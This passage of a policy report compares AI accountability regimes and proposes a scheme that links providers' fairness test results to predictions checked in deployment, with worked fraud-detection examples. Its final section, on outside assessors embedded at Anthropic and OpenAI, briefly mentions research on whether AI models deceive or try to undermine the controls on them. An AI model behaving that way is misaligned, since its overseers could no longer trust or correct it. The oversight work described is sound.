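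The law offered passive users more than the other regimes did. Someone refused a loan would learn the main reasons and could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the applicant could not sue under it.

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026, which left time to rewrite it during the 2026 session. The version in force in December 2026 may therefore differ from the 2024 text, so deployers should check the current statute before relying on the duties described here.

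### The four regimes compared

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, describes a further right to ask the deployer to explain a decision with significant effects. People will also be able to complain to the national authority, and bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain a system's documents through that authority. An explanation of one decision would not show that a tool wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, but an equality body with the monitoring records might find out.

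None of the four regimes routinely requires deployers to publish error rates by group from live use. New York comes closest, but it requires them to publish selection rates instead.

| Regime | Component tests | Evidence from use | What passive users can see or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Data checks and tests of accuracy and robustness, by the provider | Monitoring by provider and deployer, and incident reports | Notice, an explanation and a complaint to the authority, but no general right to the test results |
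| FDA device rules | Tests before sale and before planned updates, by the manufacturer | Mainly reports of harm, with studies of some devices | Public summaries and incident reports, but no accuracy figures for their own hospital |
| Local Law 144 | Test data, if historical data are insufficient | Yearly comparison of selection rates, by an independent auditor | Notice and a public summary of the audit, if the employer complies |
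| Colorado, 2024 text | Performance metrics in the deployer's assessment | Yearly review for discrimination, by the deployer | Reasons for a refusal, correction of data and an appeal |

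## Ways to combine the two methods in one accountability scheme

The EU AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems and deployers to monitor them, but it doesn't require anyone to predict results in deployment from the tests and then check the prediction. Making and checking these predictions would connect component-level and deployment-level evaluation. Each deployer would check the provider's figures against its own results, and would know to investigate when a prediction failed.

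### From bench results to a prediction

A scheme of this kind could have seven steps:

1. The provider reports the true and false positive rates for each group, with margins of error. It gives separate figures for each condition that affects them, such as paper and online forms, and for each threshold that a deployer might choose.
2. The deployer measures its own mix of conditions and the base rate in each group. For the base rate it needs the correct answers for a random sample of cases, because the cases that staff investigated in the past may be unusual.
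3. The two parties combine these figures to predict the share flagged and the precision for each group. They also agree how large a gap will trigger an audit and what error rates would end the deployment.
4. After launch, the deployer regularly compares the share flagged with the prediction. It also checks a small random sample of flagged and unflagged cases, even when nothing looks wrong.
5. If the gap is too large, an investigator finds the correct answers for a larger random sample.
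6. Whoever is responsible for the cause fixes it, or the deployer stops using the system.
7. The provider turns each new kind of failure into a bench test for the next version.

The prediction in step 3 uses the earlier formula for the share flagged, FPR + *b* × (TPR − FPR), where *b* is the base rate. If error rates differ between conditions, the deployer applies the formula to each condition and averages the results, weighting each by the number of the group's cases under that condition.

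Several organisations already do parts of this. NIST publishes false match rates by group, DWP checks some requests that its model did not flag, and Essex Police paused its cameras until it had the results of a second study. Agreeing in advance how to respond to a warning matters as much as the measurements, because a warning is of little use if nobody has to act on it.

### When a tool flags more people than predicted

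Suppose a fraud tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for a group in which 10% of claims are fraudulent. It should flag 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 17% of the group's claims, but in the first month it flags 25%.

The deployer should first rule out chance. With 1,000 claims, chance would rarely move the share by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points means something has changed. With 50 claims, the same gap could easily be luck.

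Better detection of fraud cannot explain the gap either, because a tool that caught every fraudulent claim would still flag only 19%. If just one of the other two figures has changed, it must be one of these:

false positive rate = (0.25 − 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.19

base rate = (0.25 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 21%

| | Prediction | If the false positive rate rose | If the base rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 17% | 25% | 25% |
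| False positive rate | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Precision | 47% | 32% | 69% |
| False positive share | 9% | 17% | 8% |

If the false positive rate rose, honest claimants are almost twice as likely to be flagged as the provider promised. If the base rate rose, the tool is working as promised and there is more fraud to find. Both produce the same number of flags, so telling them apart requires labelled cases, for which someone has found the correct answer.

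In this case, checking 50 randomly chosen flags is enough for an investigator to tell whether the false positive rate or the base rate rose. About 16 should prove fraudulent if the false positive rate rose, and about 34 if the base rate rose. Chance would rarely move either number by more than seven.

A count of 25 would suggest that both rates had risen. If the tool still catches 80% of fraud, the base rate would be about 16% and the false positive rate about 15%. To confirm the 80%, the investigator would also have to check claims that the tool did not flag.

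The share of claims flagged can match the prediction even when the tool's performance has worsened. If the base rate fell to 5% while the false positive rate rose to 13.7%, the tool would still flag 17% of claims, but its precision would drop from 47% to 24%. The routine sample in step 4 is meant to catch such cases.

### Who answers for the gap

An audit may find that the false positive rate has risen without showing who caused the rise. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims made online and 25% of those made on paper, because scanning garbles some addresses. If a quarter of honest claims arrive on paper, the false positive rate is 10%. If the welfare office then removes its public computers and the share on paper rises to 70%, the rate becomes 19%, although the tool has not changed.

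In that case, the provider's figures for each kind of form were right and the deployer's figure for the mix of forms was out of date. A contract could divide responsibility along these lines:

| What the audit finds | Who is answerable | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate is higher than the deployer stated | The deployer | A new prediction, and a check on whether investigators now judge claims more harshly |
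| Error rates match the provider's figures in each condition, but the mix of conditions has changed | The deployer | Better scanning, or a person to check addresses on paper claims |
| The false positive rate within one condition is higher than the provider reported | The provider, unless the deployer altered the tool or its inputs | Repair and a new test, or withdrawal |
| A change in the rules made some flagged claims honest | The deployer for reporting the change, then the provider for updating the tool | Suspension until the update is ready |
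| The error rates are as predicted, but reviews take weeks | The deployer | Faster reviews |

The deployer is responsible for noticing a higher base rate and for having enough staff to review the extra flags, even though the higher rate is not in itself anyone's fault.

DWP fills both roles for its advances model, so it would be answerable in every row. This would prevent disputes over blame, but no second party would have a reason to challenge the figures, so an outside auditor is more important.

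### Where the main duty should lie

*Provider disclosure and deployer evaluation.* In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose that deployers do much of the testing of general-purpose models, which companies adapt to uses the provider may not foresee. They argue that researchers do not yet understand how a provider's choices, such as its training data, affect fairness in the finished application. A rule requiring an unbiased model could therefore be expensive without protecting anyone.

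It could also make a model less useful. Old American property deeds sometimes contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. A model trained to avoid racist language may be unable to help find those clauses.

Raman and colleagues want providers to research how their decisions affect fairness later on, and to disclose who uses their models and for what. Deployers would disclose which groups their users belong to, how the system personalises its answers and what it is for, and would test it for fairness in that setting. The best argument for this division is that only the deployer can observe the people and procedures around a system. Lum and colleagues also found that benchmark scores are only weakly related to behaviour in realistic tasks, which supports the division.

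The argument is weaker for a product with one purpose. The provider of a face-matching algorithm knows what task the algorithm will perform and can measure false matches by group. A general-purpose model has no obvious task to measure in step 1 of the scheme, so the error rates should come from whichever company turned the model into a fraud-detection or hiring tool. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer who modifies a model significantly may count as a provider under the AI Act, which fits this arrangement.

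*Strong duties on providers.* The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems most of the testing duties. An early draft went further and required error-free and complete data, but the final text softened this requirement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for much closer outside scrutiny of providers, because testing a model just before release misses dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is concerned with losing control of AI, not with fairness, but part of its reasoning applies to fairness too. By the time a police force tests a finished face-matching algorithm, it is too late to add more photographs of Black women to the training data.

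The best argument for giving providers strong fairness duties is that the provider is often the only party able to remove the cause of an error, and one repair helps every deployer. If 300 hospitals use the same faulty model, having each discover the fault separately and then wait for the same fix wastes effort. But a provider's duty to test cannot replace evaluation in use. Apollo Research itself points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model.

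In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to connect three kinds of information about language-based AI: which organisations have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Governments could start by asking companies for figures such as usage by industry and region.

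Suppose many employers screen CVs with products built on the same model. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so none would notice that they were all rejecting the same people. A government that knew which products shared a model could look for this pattern. It would also know how often people used each product, which incident databases usually don't record, so it could turn counts of reported harm into rates.

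Stein and colleagues draw on examples from other industries. The FDA links doctors' observations of individual patients to population data, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. These comparisons may be too optimistic when applied to fairness, because an unfair rejection is much harder to notice than a plane crash. Linked reports would still miss most unfair rejections unless someone also checked random samples.

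These positions can fit into one scheme, since the provider, the deployer and the government each have figures the others need. The main dispute is over who should pay for tests and who should be liable when a prediction fails. For a tool with a fixed purpose, such as fraud detection, it seems reasonable to make the provider guarantee the tool's error rates and the deployer take responsibility for everything that depends on local conditions.

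### Small deployers

A small welfare office may have no statistician and too few cases to compare false positive rates between groups. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 12.2% takes 3,200 honest people per group, which an office doing ten checks a week would need more than six years to reach. Fifty offices using the same tool could reach that number in less than seven weeks by pooling their results.

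The provider or a regulator could pool the results and supply software that compares the share of claims flagged with the predicted share. Each office would need to supply people who can judge whether a claim is honest, whom it already employs. Pooled figures can hide a problem at one office among fifty, so each office should still make the comparison for its own claims and check 50 flagged claims if the two shares differ.

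Raman and colleagues would also adjust the duties to the size of the organisation and the danger of the system. They suggest considering how severe the harm is, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it is used and which groups bear the harm. The amount of computing power used to train the model is a poor substitute for these criteria, because even a simple statistical formula can discriminate in lending or hiring. A benefits tool, by contrast, deserves close attention under these criteria even in a small town, because applicants who need the money can't go elsewhere.

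A combined scheme also needs funding, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low-quality without the right incentives. A levy on providers, with a regulator choosing the auditors, would reduce that problem but would probably raise the price of the tools.

### Shifting the blame

When a system discriminates, the provider can say the deployer misused the model, and the deployer can say the model was faulty. Raman and colleagues argue that this blame-shifting is likely when nobody outside the two organizations knows which model a product uses or how the deployer changed it. They want providers to disclose these relationships, at least to regulators or auditors.

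Written predictions from the provider would also help. If the provider has predicted a false positive rate of 5% for online forms and an audit finds 15%, the provider has a specific discrepancy to explain. The deployer's logs must record the version and threshold in use, or the provider could reply that the audit tested a different system.

Some failures will still have no clear owner. For example, neither party may have anticipated claims written in a language the scanner cannot read. The contract could then require the deployer to handle such claims by hand until the provider has tested the scanner on them. A claimant should not have to wait while the two companies argue. Because the deployer made the decision, it should correct the decision first and recover any costs from the provider afterwards.

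### Gaming the measures

Once a measure determines who pays, both parties have a reason to manipulate it. Vadlamani and colleagues recall a dispute in the 1990s over whether Sun Microsystems had tuned its Java software to a speed test called CaffeineMark. An AI provider could likewise train a model on the cases in a fairness test. Step 7 makes this easier, because the provider learns exactly which failures the next test will contain.

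One reply is to test the next version on new cases of the same kind and keep them secret, as NIST does with its photographs. Comparing test scores with live results is a further safeguard. If a provider claims a false positive rate of 0.05 when the true rate is 0.1, the deployer in the example would expect 12.5% of claims to be flagged but would see 17%. A gap like this would trigger an audit of the provider's own figures.

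The deployer can also cheat. It could state a base rate of 21% when the true rate is 10%, which would raise the predicted share flagged to 25% and hide a near doubling of the false positive rate. Its caseworkers could also refuse doubtful claims, which would make more flags look correct. An outside auditor should therefore draw the random samples and have a second investigator judge some of the cases without knowing what the first decided or whether the tool flagged the case.

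Vadlamani and colleagues suggest that auditors keep updating an estimate of the risk that a system has broken a limit, such as a maximum gap between groups. This discourages deployers from gaming the audit by checking so few cases that no gap is statistically significant, because the estimated risk would stay uncertain and a regulator could refuse to treat that as a pass.

### Monitoring and privacy

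Raman and colleagues warn that recording which groups people belong to can endanger some of them, such as noncitizens and queer people, if the wrong people get the data. They recommend collecting as few characteristics as possible, storing them separately and giving only auditors and agencies access.

The routine comparison needs only the number of claims and flags in each group, so no individual record has to leave the deployer. For more detailed questions, an auditor can send code to the data holder, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

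People type private matters into chatbots, so Stein and colleagues propose that researchers study conversations that users have agreed to donate, or use methods that remove personal details first. Providers may object that publishing figures on who uses their models, and where, would help competitors. Stein and colleagues accept that such data are commercially sensitive but suggest that publishing some of them could encourage useful competition.

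The labelled audit is harder to defend. To estimate missed fraud, investigators must check people whom the tool did not flag and who may have given no reason for suspicion. An audit should use records the office already holds where possible, to spare these people intrusions such as Amsterdam's home visits, and take the smallest sample sufficient for the estimate. Even then, some honest people are investigated so that others are treated more fairly.

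### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Auditors can check a provider's figures only if they have access to its models and records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors more access than such companies usually allow.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models'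 design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Redactions can limit what readers learn from an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

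*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review with stricter formal terms, states that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential material to reveal.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

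- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions in one large training run, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
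- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not give Transluce employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

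In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

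OpenAI's first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", according to the company statement that Mowshowitz quotes, so their announced scope excludes fairness in deployment. Anthropic's arrangement covers its models, safety practices and risk management, which might include fairness, but METR's two reports from October and November are about misaligned behaviour and the pace of research. Neither company has announced a comparison of error rates between groups of people affected by its customers' products.

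Even a broader scope would cover only part of the scheme. An assessor inside a provider could verify the error rates in step 1 and look for the same fault across many customers, but could not see how a welfare office handles a flag. Seeing that would require similar access to the deployer's records and staff.

One term of these agreements would also be useful there. It lets METR, Apollo Research and Transluce tell readers when missing information limited their conclusions. Under the same term, an auditor of a benefits tool could report that the department had refused to release the false positive rate for disabled claimants, even if the rate stayed secret.
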